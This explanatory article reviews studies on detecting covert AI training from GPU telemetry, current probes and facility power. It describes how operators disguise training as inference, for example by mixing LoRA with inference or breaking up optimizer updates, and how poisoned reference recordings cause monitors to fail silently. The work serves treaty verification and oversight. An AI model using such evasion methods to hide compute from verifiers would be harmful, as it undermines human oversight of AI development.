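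Some disguises were visible outside the GPU. During 49 runs on a desktop with an RTX 5080, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. In undisguised runs, wall power rose by about 0.97 watts for each additional watt the chip reported, so the chip's NVML reading followed real changes in power well. Ordinary AI and scientific work used 68–80 watts outside the GPU. Four families of disguise used 180–230 watts there because they kept the CPU busy, and the GPU's own readings didn't include this power. The extra power was easy to notice on a desktop with one GPU, but it would be a smaller share of the total in a server with eight much more powerful chips.

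### Eight GPUs and missing chatbots

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the verifier has the advantage where it matters most, because disguised training was easiest to detect when it ran on several GPUs. Even the classifier fitted only to undisguised work caught at least 72% of this multi-GPU training. This supports their explanation that GPUs working together have to communicate, which gives the operator more to hide.

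The 99.6% figure for unseen multi-GPU disguises is less certain than it looks. The four families of disguise extend two single-GPU strategies, with two versions of each, so when Rahman and Tajdari left one family out, the classifier still had examples of similar disguises. No test used more than one eight-GPU server or trained a model larger than 70 billion parameters. A training run of 10^26 operations might use 20,000 chips in thousands of servers, connected by a different kind of network. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to remain distinctive, but they haven't tested it.

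Work on larger clusters has begun. *TRACE artifact* is a public repository for a study of what data-centre telemetry can reveal about large training runs. It contains the specification, code and computed outputs, but the raw telemetry from the study's two real cases is not public.

Rahman and Tajdari also write that their classifier learned to recognize the NVLink traffic in which GPUs share weights and combine gradients. None of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can't have recognized it directly, but it may have picked up indirect effects. Power can fall while chips communicate, as it did in Kim and colleagues' run, and GPUs without NVLink can exchange data over PCIe, which two of the readings measure. The high detection rates could therefore be correct even if the explanation is wrong. Repeating the test without the power and PCIe features would show how much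 the classifier depends on them.

Some of the workload counts are also inconsistent. Rahman and Tajdari report 162 distinct workloads in one place and 149 in a table, while the categories they list add up to 152. Part of the difference comes from non-AI workloads, which they count as either 19 or 16. The numbers of runs do add up to 1,404, so the discrepancy probably doesn't affect the accuracy figures. But it leaves some doubt about how varied the examples were, which matters for a classifier that has to handle unfamiliar workloads.

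A more serious gap, which Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge, is that they did not test inference for many users at once, which is what a chatbot's servers do all day. This and prefill on dedicated chips are the permitted workloads most likely to resemble training. The false-alarm rate of 3.06% also pools inference with rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips, some of which may be much easier to tell from training. The experiment therefore gives no way to estimate the rate on real chatbot servers, which could be higher or lower.

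The 867 training runs have no separate category for reinforcement learning. In a project like Olmo 3, a classifier fitted mainly to ordinary training might miss both groups of chips, because one group runs inference and the other spends much of its time waiting.

All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard software framework for AI. An operator who wrote low-level GPU programs could control the chip's activity more finely, but Rahman and Tajdari did not test this.

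### Replications and replies

Rahman and Tajdari released the paper on 17 June 2026 and presented it at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. No corrected version or full replication appears to have followed. They published the source code for their workloads, so another team could generate new recordings. But they never published the dataset or the fitted classifier, according to the documentation of WorkloadTruth, a small software tool that builds on their work. If that is right, nobody outside the team can recheck the 98.2% figure without repeating the runs.

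The closest independent support comes from *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study on a single GPU. It fitted a model only to power recordings of Llama language models in training, then measured how far other recordings were from those examples. Training of Qwen, another family of language models, was close to them and inference was farther away, which suggests that the pattern isn't specific to one model family. But training of an image classifier was also farther away, and training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary, so the method recognizes something narrower than training in general.

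In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) ran similar tests with a current probe instead of NVML. They held out AI models in one test and disguises in another, and found that unfamiliar disguises were harder to handle than unfamiliar models. Rahman and Tajdari similarly found that new undisguised workloads reduced accuracy only slightly, while some new disguises reduced it a great deal.

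Gargiulo and Kulp also cite 98.2% as Rahman and Tajdari's average accuracy on unseen disguises. That figure comes from the ordinary cross-validation, in which the classifier had trained on examples of the disguises. The average on unseen disguises was 95.2%, or 92.2% with the white-box strategies included.

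## What does a current probe owned by the verifier add?

Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator's software could report NVML values it never measured, or replay readings from permitted work while training runs. A better classifier wouldn't help, because its input would still be falsified. A current probe measures the electricity flowing into the card rather than relying on the operator's software.

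### How the coil works

The probe in the 2026 experiments is a Rogowski coil, a long, thin spiral of wire that loops around the supply cable. A current produces a magnetic field around its cable. When the current changes, the field changes too, and this induces a voltage in the coil. Ray and Hewson (2000), in *High Performance Rogowski Current Transducers*, give the relation as:

E = H × dI/dt

Here E is the voltage, dI/dt is how fast the current changes, and H is the coil's sensitivity, which depends on its cross-section and turns per metre. For a typical coil, H is 18 billionths of a volt-second per ampere. If a chip's current rises by 20 amperes in a millisecond, this coil produces 0.36 millivolts. If the same rise takes a second, the coil produces 0.36 microvolts. A steady current of any size produces no voltage.

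An integrator circuit adds up the coil's output voltage over time to recover a trace of the current. It also amplifies slow noise and drift, so designers weaken its response to slow changes. The probe that Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson used is specified only for frequencies from 34 cycles a second upward, so it can't show whether a chip is drawing a steady 300 watts or a steady 600. A verifier who wants to measure total energy use needs another instrument.

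A training iteration that lasts several seconds is also too slow for the probe to trace directly, but the probe can still detect the repeating pattern of iterations. A working GPU's current fluctuates rapidly, and more strongly in some phases of the work than in others. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the strength of these fluctuations over two-millisecond frames. The resulting curve, called the envelope, rises and falls with the phases of training.

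A Rogowski coil works without a driver, a password or any readings from the chip. According to IEEE's *Rogowski Coils (rcs)*, engineers can wrap a flexible coil around live equipment without interrupting the circuit, and the coil adds negligible load. The operator can change the current by changing what the chip computes, but no software setting changes how the coil responds to a given current.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped the probe around all the positive wires of the card's auxiliary supply. The return wires carry current in the opposite direction, so a loop around both sets would measure almost nothing. Kimpson notes that a probe in this position misses whatever the card draws through its PCIe slot, although Gargiulo and Kulp describe the reading as the total current drawn by the GPU. The PCIe standard allows up to 75 watts through the slot, and NVIDIA rates the H200 NVL at up to 600 watts,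 so the probe could miss as much as an eighth of the card's power.

### From spying to monitoring

Security researchers had already used similar signals to spy on neural networks. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable and worked out the structure of the network the GPU was running, including the type, order and size of its layers. The method worked even for ResNet101, an image classifier about a hundred layers deep.

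Maia and colleagues' method relied on the fact that a GPU running a network finishes one operation before it starts the next. The signal drops sharply between operations, which divides the recording into segments. They found that the signal within a segment depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not on the data's values. A verifier needs only the kind of operation to tell what kind of work a chip is doing.

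Other researchers used such signals for defence. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a programme on analogue signals at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and a 2019 system that recognized abnormal programs on small devices from their electromagnetic emissions. They also cite MagTracer, a 2023 system that uses magnetic signals to detect cryptojacking, the secret use of someone else's GPU to mine cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking and covert training both involve hiding what a GPU is doing. However, mining repeats one narrow calculation, while training shares much of its arithmetic with inference.

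### 930 recordings of one chip

Gargiulo (Pivotal Research) and Kulp (Intelligence Security Laboratories) recorded a single H200 NVL at a nominal 10 million readings a second. Each five-second recording contains about 49 million readings, while Rahman and Tajdari's method would collect 45 readings in the same time.

| Work | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 170 |
| LoRA | 170 |
| Training with gradient accumulation (several batches per optimizer update) | 170 |
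| Inference | 170 |
| Non-AI work | 250 |

The AI recordings cover seventeen open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS. There are ten recordings of each model for each kind of AI work, and ten of each of the 25 non-AI workloads, which include sorting, copying memory and idling. Gargiulo and Kulp reloaded the model for every recording so that the chip's earlier activity could not affect the result.

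Each model used the same batch size for inference as for training, so the classifier could not distinguish training from inference by batch size. But the inference runs consisted only of forward passes over whole batches of text, as in prefill. None of the recordings included decode, which takes up most of the time when a chatbot writes a long answer.

The classifier uses 30 features. Of these, 22 describe how the signal's strength is spread across slow and fast oscillations, such as the share below 2,000 cycles a second. The other eight describe the envelope, including how often it repeats. None of the 30 depends on the absolute size of the current, so a chip that produces the same pattern at half the strength gives the same feature values.

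One random forest picks out recordings of AI work, and a second picks out training. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this two-stage classifier on model families that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was 97%, and its macro-averaged F1 score was 0.955.

F1 combines precision and recall. For training, precision is the share of recordings labelled as training that really are training, and recall is the detection rate:

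F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro-averaged score is the plain average of the F1 scores for training, inference and non-AI work, so each class counts equally however many recordings it has. Because 510 of the 930 recordings are of training, a classifier that labelled everything as training would be right 55% of the time, but its macro-averaged F1 would be only 0.24.

Kimpson later made 300 new recordings following the same experimental design, with the same kind of chip and probe, and his version of the classifier scored 0.933. This supports the basic result well, at least on this kind of chip.

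### Slow signals and the optimizer update

The probe can measure changes much faster than those that turned out to matter. Frequencies above 20 kHz made up less than 0.5% of the signal's strength in the forward pass, the backward pass and inference, and about 1.5% in the optimizer update. Kimpson similarly found that 99.3% of the variation during training was below 20 kHz.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases differ most clearly below 200 cycles a second, and the speed of the work helps explain why. In one of their set-ups, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with 40 layers took 1.24 seconds to train on two batches, or about 0.6 seconds per batch. If the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, the chip spends about 5 milliseconds on each layer going forward and 10 going back. A pattern that repeats with every layer would then occur about 200 times a second in the forward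 pass and 100 times in the backward pass. This rough calculation fits their finding. The card's capacitors also smooth out many of the fastest changes before they reach the cable.

A verifier could use a much slower recorder. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 94.6%. It was 92.1% at twice that rate, so differences of a few points between rates may be chance. At two bytes a reading, recording 20,000 chips at 38,000 readings a second instead of the full rate would cut the data from about 390 gigabytes a second to 1.5.

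The optimizer update is the most recognizable part of training. While the arithmetic circuits wait for memory, the current fluctuates less, and the remaining fluctuations shift towards low frequencies. This appears in the envelope as a brief, deep dip. The coil can't sense steady current, so the dip doesn't directly show a drop in power, although power probably falls too.

Inference has no optimizer update, so such a dip is evidence of training even when the rest of the recording consists of forward passes. A recording that misses the update lacks this evidence. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update, and for three models they reduced the number of batches per update to make it fit. Iterations took about five seconds in the B300 training run that Kim and colleagues described, so a five-second recording would often start or end partway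 through an update. A verifier would need longer recordings for such runs.

### 680 recordings of disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, again with seventeen models and ten recordings of each. The table's second column gives the detection rates for a classifier fitted only to ordinary work. The third column is for a hardened classifier fitted to examples of the other three disguises but not the one being tested. The last is for a hardened classifier fitted to examples of every disguise but none from the model being tested.

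| Disguise | Ordinary work only | Hardened, new disguise | Hardened, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing training down | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixing full fine-tuning with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference, with an added rule for the update | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

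The ranges are 95% intervals for the average detection rate, showing how much it might change with a different selection of models. Even the mixed LoRA disguise was fairly easy to detect once the classifier had examples of it. No column combines a new disguise with a new model, although an operator training a secret model could use both.

The disguises also slowed training. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report speeds, the chip processed 28% to 69% fewer training tokens a second than in ordinary full fine-tuning, so the same run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. All of these disguises slowed training by more than the 20% that Scher and Thiergart had imagined a state accepting to hide its training. The hardened classifier still detected three of them at least 99% of the time.

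Mixing LoRA with inference reduced performance by 34% to 69% compared with full fine-tuning. An operator who wanted LoRA in the first place would lose more, because ordinary LoRA runs faster than full fine-tuning. LoRA is also a poor way to train a large new model, so here too the weakness matters less for a rule against large training runs.

### The rule for the update

The LoRA disguise was hard to detect because the classifier's features summarize the whole recording, while the update takes up only about 1% of it, or 50 milliseconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself. It uses a finer version of the envelope, e, measured over half-millisecond frames:

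dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of e) / (median of e)

If e is usually 10 amperes but averages 3.2 in its quietest 20 milliseconds, the dip depth is 0.68, about the median for the disguised LoRA recordings. The rule also requires more than half of the signal's strength during the dip to lie below 10 kHz. This excludes periods when the chip is idle, when the signal is also quiet but consists mostly of high-frequency noise and a 500 kHz tone. When a recording labelled as inference passes both tests, the rule relabels it as training.

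They set the threshold for dip depth using only ordinary recordings. For each version of the classifier, they chose the lowest value at which the rule relabelled no recording of inference or non-AI work. The thresholds were between 0.32 and 0.47. This guarantees that the rule adds no false alarms on the recordings used to set it, so its perfect score on those recordings is not evidence that it works elsewhere.

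To get a fairer estimate, Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold on some of the ordinary recordings and counted false alarms on the others. The rule then added 0.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate of the classifier fitted only to ordinary work. It added 2.5 points for the hardened classifier tested on a new disguise, and 1.4 points for the one tested on a new model. In the chatbot data centre, an extra 2.5 points would wrongly flag another 375 of the 15,000 chips with honestly declared workloads in each round of recordings.

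The rate could be higher on real chatbot servers. Decode, like the optimizer update, is limited by memory bandwidth, so a short stretch of decode between long stretches of prefill might produce a similar dip. The recordings contain no decode, so they don't show how often this would happen.

The 98–100% detection rate should also be read with some caution. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold using ordinary recordings, but they designed the rule specifically to catch the LoRA disguise. They did not test it against an operator who knew about the rule, and they describe their disguises as first insights, not a comprehensive test.

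### A problem with prefill

Hardening may also cause more false alarms. Kimpson fitted both versions of the random forest, without the added rule, to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and then applied them to his recordings of a much smaller model. Both versions flagged all the undisguised training and none of the decode, but the hardened version also flagged every recording of prefill as training. The version fitted only to ordinary work flagged 2.4% of prefill, but it completely missed one of three runs in which training and inference shared the chip.

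The disguised examples may be the cause. Many of them consist largely of inference passes but are labelled "training", so hardening could lead a classifier to associate inference passes with training. Kimpson's version also used fewer features and a lower sampling rate than Gargiulo and Kulp's, which may also have contributed, and it reached a macro-averaged F1 of only 0.891 even on their recordings. Still, a classifier like this one could lead to constant false accusations against an operator that ran prefill on dedicated chips. A signature check, which Kimpson built with the same kind of probe, compares the current with recordings of the declared work, so it doesn't need examples of disguises.

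### Compared with the chip's own counters

The coil's extra speed makes little difference unless the verifier uses it to find the update. Without the rule that does this, the hardened classifier detected the LoRA disguise 48–88% of the time, while Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, using NVML, detected a similar disguise 42.6% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the probe, because Rahman and Tajdari's attackers had knowledge of the classifier. Adding the rule raised the probe's detection rate to at least 98%, and the rule could not work with readings taken once a second.

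The tradeoff is that the verifier gets one signal instead of nine. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest combining the probe with the chip's counters. An operator who falsified the counters would then have to make them agree with the independently measured current.

Using the probe also requires someone to enter the data centre, fit the coil and stop the operator from tampering with it or with the equipment that records its output. Gargiulo and Kulp think the authority would probably need to monitor the site continuously. The operator may object, because a probe this fast could expose confidential details of the operator's models.

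Their experiment leaves open how to monitor many GPUs. All the recordings come from one H200 NVL, a card with its own supply cable. The SXM version of the H200 plugs into a board shared with other GPUs and has no separate cable for a coil to enclose. A verifier might have to put one coil around the supply to several chips, then either separate their signals or detect training in the combined signal. If the chips do the same work in step, their fluctuations could reinforce one another. If one trains while the others serve a chatbot, the others could hide the signal from its update. Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs either.

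Rahman has planned a project that could begin to fill this gap. The Manifund proposal, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, describes a rig with six RTX 3090 GPUs, a $150 Rogowski coil, microphones, a thermal camera and twelve Hall-effect sensors. Hall-effect sensors respond to steady as well as changing magnetic fields, so they could measure the steady current that a Rogowski coil misses.

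## Can readings be checked against the specific work declared?

A verifier can use the classifiers of Rahman and Tajdari or of Gargiulo and Kulp to test whether a chip is training. The verifier can instead check whether the chip is doing the work its operator declared, which requires examples of only that work.

Knowing whether a chip is training isn't enough to tell whether it is doing its declared work. A chip in the chatbot data centre could be mining cryptocurrency, which is neither training nor the declared work. A chip running a permitted fine-tuning job is training as declared.

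### Templates for warheads and chips

Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice. Suppose a state agrees to dismantle 100 warheads and presents 100 sealed containers. Inspectors could test each container for general attributes of a warhead, such as a plutonium mass above a certain threshold. Or they could measure the radiation from one warhead they accept as genuine and use it as a template, checking whether each container gives off the same pattern. A device can make the comparison and display only whether the two match, so the inspectors needn't learn how the warhead is built.

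Kimpson, citing a 2015 review by Yan and Glaser, likens recordings of declared work to the template used in warhead verification. The hard part of that method is proving that the template is authentic. If the state supplies a dummy warhead as the template, every similar dummy will match it.

*ShadowScope* (2025) describes a related method from computer security, golden-model validation, which compares a GPU program's behavior against a trusted reference from earlier runs known to be good. Unlike an owner who wants to protect a GPU from attackers, an operator under a treaty may want that reference to be wrong.

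Scher and Thiergart proposed a comparison of this kind for AI chips, which Kimpson calls the signature check. It works as follows:

1. The operator gives the verifier temporary access to the chips and the code they run.
2. The verifier records the chips' signals during each permitted workload.
3. The access ends, but the verifier continues to monitor the signals.
4. The verifier investigates any signal that isn't close enough to the recordings.

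The recordings come from the chips under inspection, so the check doesn't have to generalize from one chip to another. Evasion should also be harder. Training whose readings resemble cryptocurrency mining might get past a classifier that looks for training, but those readings would still not match what is expected of a chip declared to serve a chatbot.

Baker and colleagues suggested a variant in which the verifier records the permitted work on its own chips. The operator then can't interfere with the recordings, but the recordings have to match signals from different chips.

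Scher and Thiergart left several questions open, including how stable a chip's signals are over time, how finely to define a workload, and how often the verifier would have to investigate. Kimpson found no earlier experiment of the signature check with sensors outside the chip, so he ran one.

### An isolation forest for declared work

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 NVL, using a probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's. All the AI work used a language model with 168 million parameters.

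| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Idle | 8.8 |
| Decode | 1.2 |
| Prefill | 0.2 |
| Undisguised training | 5.5 |
| Training that alternates with inference | 2.9 |
| Training alongside inference (co-location) | 0.7 |
| Training with altered timing or a lower power limit | 1.7 |
| Non-AI work | 2.4 |

The declared workloads were decode, prefill and idle. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and summarized each with 25 features adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's. He then fitted an isolation forest to 680 windows of declared work, about 57 minutes in all. Half of the windows were decode, a quarter were prefill, a quarter were idle, and none contained training.

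An isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate one example from the others. To build each tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of windows, chooses a feature at random and splits the sample at a random value of that feature. It then splits each group again in the same way. A window that resembles many others takes many splits to isolate, while an unusual one is soon alone. The standard score is:

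s = 2^(−h / c)

Here h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window, and c is the number expected for a sample of that size. Kimpson used 500 trees and otherwise kept his software's default settings, which means samples of 256 windows and a c of about 10.2. A window that takes 14 splits scores about 0.39, while one that takes five scores about 0.71. (Each tree stops after eight splits and estimates how many more it would have needed.)

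To decide which scores were suspicious, Kimpson used another 340 windows of declared work from a different day, half decode and half idle. He set the threshold at 0.629, the score that 5% of these windows exceeded, which corresponds to about seven splits. The reference therefore consists of the recordings used to fit the forest and those used to set the threshold.

Kimpson's monitor scores a new, overlapping window every second. It starts an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold, so one odd window isn't enough to trigger it. The alarm ends after five windows in a row score below the threshold.

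### All 188 hidden episodes

The signature check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows in every group of disguises, although the forest was given no examples of training. It flagged every co-location window, in which a training program and an inference program share the chip and the driver switches between them. These recordings came from the days on which Kimpson developed the method, so this test is less independent than the monitor's, which used a separate day.

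On that day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5.1 seconds and four minutes, within declared inference. He excluded four that the recording had cut short. The monitor detected all the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. That is about as quick as the rule allows, since three flagged windows take two to three seconds to arrive.

In 47 of the 188 detected episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began. Many of these alarms were probably left over from the previous episode, since an alarm ends only after at least five clear windows. Kimpson counted such an episode as detected only if the monitor flagged at most 20% of the windows in the gaps between episodes. This rule excludes monitors that are nearly always in alarm, but it doesn't show that the monitor would have detected those 47 episodes if no alarm had already been on. The median delay covers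 only the other 141 episodes.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during an idle period. At that rate, 15,000 chips running their declared work in the chatbot data centre would produce about 1,700 false alarms an hour for the verifier. The rule could be somewhat stricter, because the monitor still detected every episode when Kimpson required five flagged windows out of five.

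The false-alarm rate for inference is much less certain. Kimpson's test day included no declared prefill and only 0.475 hours of uninterrupted decode. The monitor raised no alarms during that decode, but this result is statistically compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms an hour.

The margin between the scores of declared and undeclared work is also small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while undisguised training, co-location and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The two ranges overlapped only in the first window of each decode recording. Kimpson estimated that the threshold might have been as high as 0.641 with a different choice of recordings. The lowest score in the co-location run that most resembled declared work was 0.658, only 0.017 higher.

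### Compared with a classifier

Kimpson also fitted a two-stage random forest, the kind of classifier Gargiulo and Kulp used, to recordings from the same chip. He gave it examples of training but left out the type of disguise he was testing. It also detected all 188 episodes and every window of co-location. Its worst result was 76%, on one run with altered timing. It raised three false alarms in the 0.475 hours of decode, while the signature check raised none, but the test was too short to show which method has the lower false-alarm rate.

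The classifier gave a score of exactly zero to 98.8% of the declared windows used to set its threshold, so the threshold was also zero. Once the first stage had labelled a window as AI work, the classifier flagged it if even one of the second stage's 500 trees voted for training. A small change in the declared work could therefore cause many false alarms.

Kimpson's replica of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did much worse. He fitted it to separate recordings that did not include his declared workloads, and it detected only 0.6% of the hardest co-location run and flagged all the declared prefill as training. A classifier, like the signature check, seems to need recordings of the declared work. In this experiment the signature check was at most slightly better at finding training, so its main advantage was that it needed no examples of training.

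An alarm from the signature check indicates undeclared work, while one from the classifier indicates training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the signature check was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time, and the classifier correctly raised no alarm.

### Loud and silent failures

The signature check can fail if its reference is incomplete. Suppose the operator declares decode, prefill and idle, but inspectors record only decode. Nobody has cheated, but the forest has no examples of an idle chip. Kimpson tested two versions of this mistake:

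| Work used to fit the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden episodes detected | Alarms during declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 188 of 188 | One in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | Most began with an alarm already on | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0 of 188 | None |

When idle was missing from both parts of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for nearly the whole idle period and flagged all the declared prefill. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless in this state, but inspectors can tell from the constant alarms that something is wrong with their recordings.

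Adding idle recordings when setting the threshold but not when fitting the forest caused a worse failure. A forest fitted only to decode gives idle windows high anomaly scores. Idle recordings made up half of those used to set the threshold, so it rose to 0.786. Hidden training scored below that, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so inspectors had no warning of what Kimpson calls a silent failure.

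A failure that triggers no alarms can also hide one that otherwise would. Prefill was missing from this reference too, which would normally have caused constant alarms, but the higher threshold prevented them.

An operator could cause a silent failure deliberately by training while the verifier makes the recordings. Kimpson added 18 windows (about 90 seconds) of undisguised training to the 340 that set the threshold, so training made up just over 5% of the total. Since the threshold is the score that 5% of the windows exceed, it rose to the level of the training windows. The monitor then no longer detected any of the hardest co-location run.

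If the recordings used to fit the forest include training, the forest treats training as normal. When Kimpson added 50 windows of training (just over four minutes, or 7% of the total), the monitor missed all the full fine-tuning in a separate recording but still flagged all the LoRA. The hardest co-location run was less affected, and its typical detection rate fell to zero only when training reached 60% of the recordings used for fitting.

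### How to trust the reference

Kimpson's main remedy is to have the verifier witness the recordings under conditions in which the operator can't train. The temporary access to code that Scher and Thiergart propose could help, because inspectors could check what each program does before recording it. They would also need to ensure that no other program was running. Kimpson's recordings don't test how well inspectors could do this, because he ran all the work himself.

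The verifier should also record the work in several sessions. In a small additional test by Kimpson, a reference made from about four minutes of one decode recording flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same recording. His full reference, which drew on several days, flagged only five of 850 windows across five decode recordings, and each was the first window in its recording.

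Idle signals varied more, and the idle recordings largely determined the threshold. The check flagged 9% of idle windows on the day Kimpson set the threshold, but only 0.1% on the test day, which was one day earlier. The recorder may have contributed to this variation because it had no filter to remove oscillations too fast for it to record properly, which can appear in the data as slower ones. When the chip is idle and draws little current, these oscillations could account for most of the recorded variation. Kimpson did not test whether a filter would change the results.

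After making the reference, the verifier can test the monitor on known training, a check Kimpson calls a positive control. A monitor with the complete reference flagged 100% of undisguised training. The monitor that had silently missed all 188 episodes flagged 0.17% of it, so one such test would have exposed the failure.

Testing the monitor only on undisguised training can miss some failures. After Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but none of the hardest co-location run. A test that ran training alongside inference would have exposed this failure. A verifier who uses the signature check therefore needs examples of training that resemble declared work as closely as hidden training might, even though the forest can be fitted without any.

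Kimpson also recommends testing the monitor with declared workloads that were left out of the reference. If they raise no alarms, something may have pushed the threshold too high.

### From one small model to many large ones

The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples is more than 400 times the size of Kimpson's. His detection rates cover only windows that contain a complete optimizer update, and many five-second windows of a larger run would not contain one. Large training runs also use many chips, while he tested one chip and measured only its current.

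A real operator would have far more to declare. A company may serve dozens of models to varying numbers of users, and each combination could produce different signals. Every addition to the reference widens the range of signals that the verifier accepts, which could make training easier to hide. The verifier might also need new recordings whenever the company releases a model or changes its serving software. Kimpson did not test how quickly these problems would grow.

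An agreement could limit the problem by requiring operators to declare every workload, so that anything undeclared would count as an anomaly by rule. This suits a data centre that serves a few models in a regular pattern much better than a cloud company, whose customers can run whatever programs they like.

Kimpson also did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the monitor. His recordings did not include LoRA mixed with inference, the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. Rahman and Tajdari's attackers became much more successful once they could examine the classifier, and Kimpson's scores for declared and hidden work were close together, which suggests that an informed operator could evade the signature check too. His results therefore show that the check can detect disguises it has no examples of, but not that it would work against a government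 determined to defeat it.

### Checking the size of a model

A declaration may also specify which model the chips serve. Kimpson used only one model, so his experiment doesn't show whether the signature check would detect a substitute. In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) address the narrower question of whether the model running during inference is at least, or at most, the size its operator claims. A customer paying for a large model might want to know that the cloud company isn't serving a smaller, cheaper one. A regulator could use an upper limit to check that a company isn't running a larger model than it declared. Li, who co-authored *Wave*, presents this work in *Verifiable AI* as oversight that preserves privacy.

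Wave uses the chip's performance counters, including counts of arithmetic operations and bytes loaded from memory. These counts depend on the model's dimensions, because the chip loads every layer's weights for each token it generates. Suppose a layer begins with three square matrices that are each d weights wide, and each weight takes two bytes. The chip must load 3 × d² × 2 = 6d² bytes for them. If the counters show about 101 million bytes, d is about 4,096. The widths of the layers and the number of layers give an estimate of the model's size.

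The software then searches for a model that would violate the operator's claim but still fit the counter readings. The published test code, sept-usc's *Wave*, sets the claimed limits 25% below or above the model's true size. For a 10-billion-parameter model, a claimed minimum of 7.5 billion should pass, because no model below 7.5 billion should fit the readings. A claimed minimum of 12.5 billion should fail, because the real model fits them and is smaller than the claimed minimum.

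The tests of minimum size use versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on NVIDIA's RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100 GPUs. The tests of maximum size also cover the case where an operator splits a model's matrix multiplications into smaller ones to make the model look smaller. They use 13 split versions and one unsplit version of a single layer design.

A correct size doesn't rule out hidden training, because a chip could serve the declared model and train another between requests. The counters for the declared model would still fit the claim. Wave also collects its counters with Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA profiler that runs on the same machine as the model. If the operator controls that machine, the verifier has the same reason to distrust these counters as to distrust the NVML readings.

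## Can a building's power meter reveal a large training run?

A meter on a building's supply removes the need for a probe on every card, but it measures thousands of chips at once, and only after their power supplies have smoothed out the fastest changes. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) puts the limit on time resolution for a whole facility at roughly 50 milliseconds. That would blur the optimizer update, which Gargiulo and Kulp's added rule relies on. The iteration cadence, the rate at which a run repeats its cycle of computing and communicating, is slow enough to remain visible.

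### Why thousands of chips pulse together

The chips in a synchronous training run pause together to combine their gradients. If each of the 5,000 hidden chips in the chatbot data centre draws 300 watts less while it communicates, the building's load falls by 1.5 megawatts and rises again when the next iteration begins, perhaps once a second.

The power draw of the 15,000 chips serving the chatbot fluctuates too, but users send requests at different times, so some chips' power rises while others' falls. Suppose these chips work in 1,875 independent groups of eight, and each group's power typically varies by 2.4 kilowatts. The combined fluctuation grows with the square root of the number of groups, so the total varies by about 2.4 × √1,875, or roughly 100 kilowatts. That is a fifteenth of the training swing, although the chatbot has three times as many chips. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72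 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes the same contrast between training and ordinary data-centre work. Demand for a chatbot also changes over the day and affects every server together, but much too slowly to look like a one-second cycle.

Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) published the measured power trace of a large training job at Microsoft in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. Most of the variation in power was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). They report that training can make a single data centre's load swing by tens of megawatts, in cycles lasting from less than a second to tens of seconds.

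A data centre's workload can cause regular power swings that are measurable on the public grid. According to Cheerla, the Virginia utility Dominion spent about a year recording with instruments called synchrophasors. Some of the swings came from data-centre load repeating about 0.4 times a second, though engineers first took them for a stability problem. Cheerla attributes this rhythm to the workload but does not confirm that the workload was training.

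Researchers outside the companies have little data of this kind. The open traces from Wang and colleagues measure GPUs, not buildings. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, found no public measurements of the newest data centres, so they built a mathematical model of training power from published studies of GPUs and the grid.

### A simulated building

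*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used that model to test whether a verifier could find a hidden run. In the simulated building, one large job takes 90% of the peak power, four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning runs share the remaining 5%. The large job is inference if the operator is honest and training if not. The small jobs run in both cases, so the verifier must detect a large training run among smaller ones.

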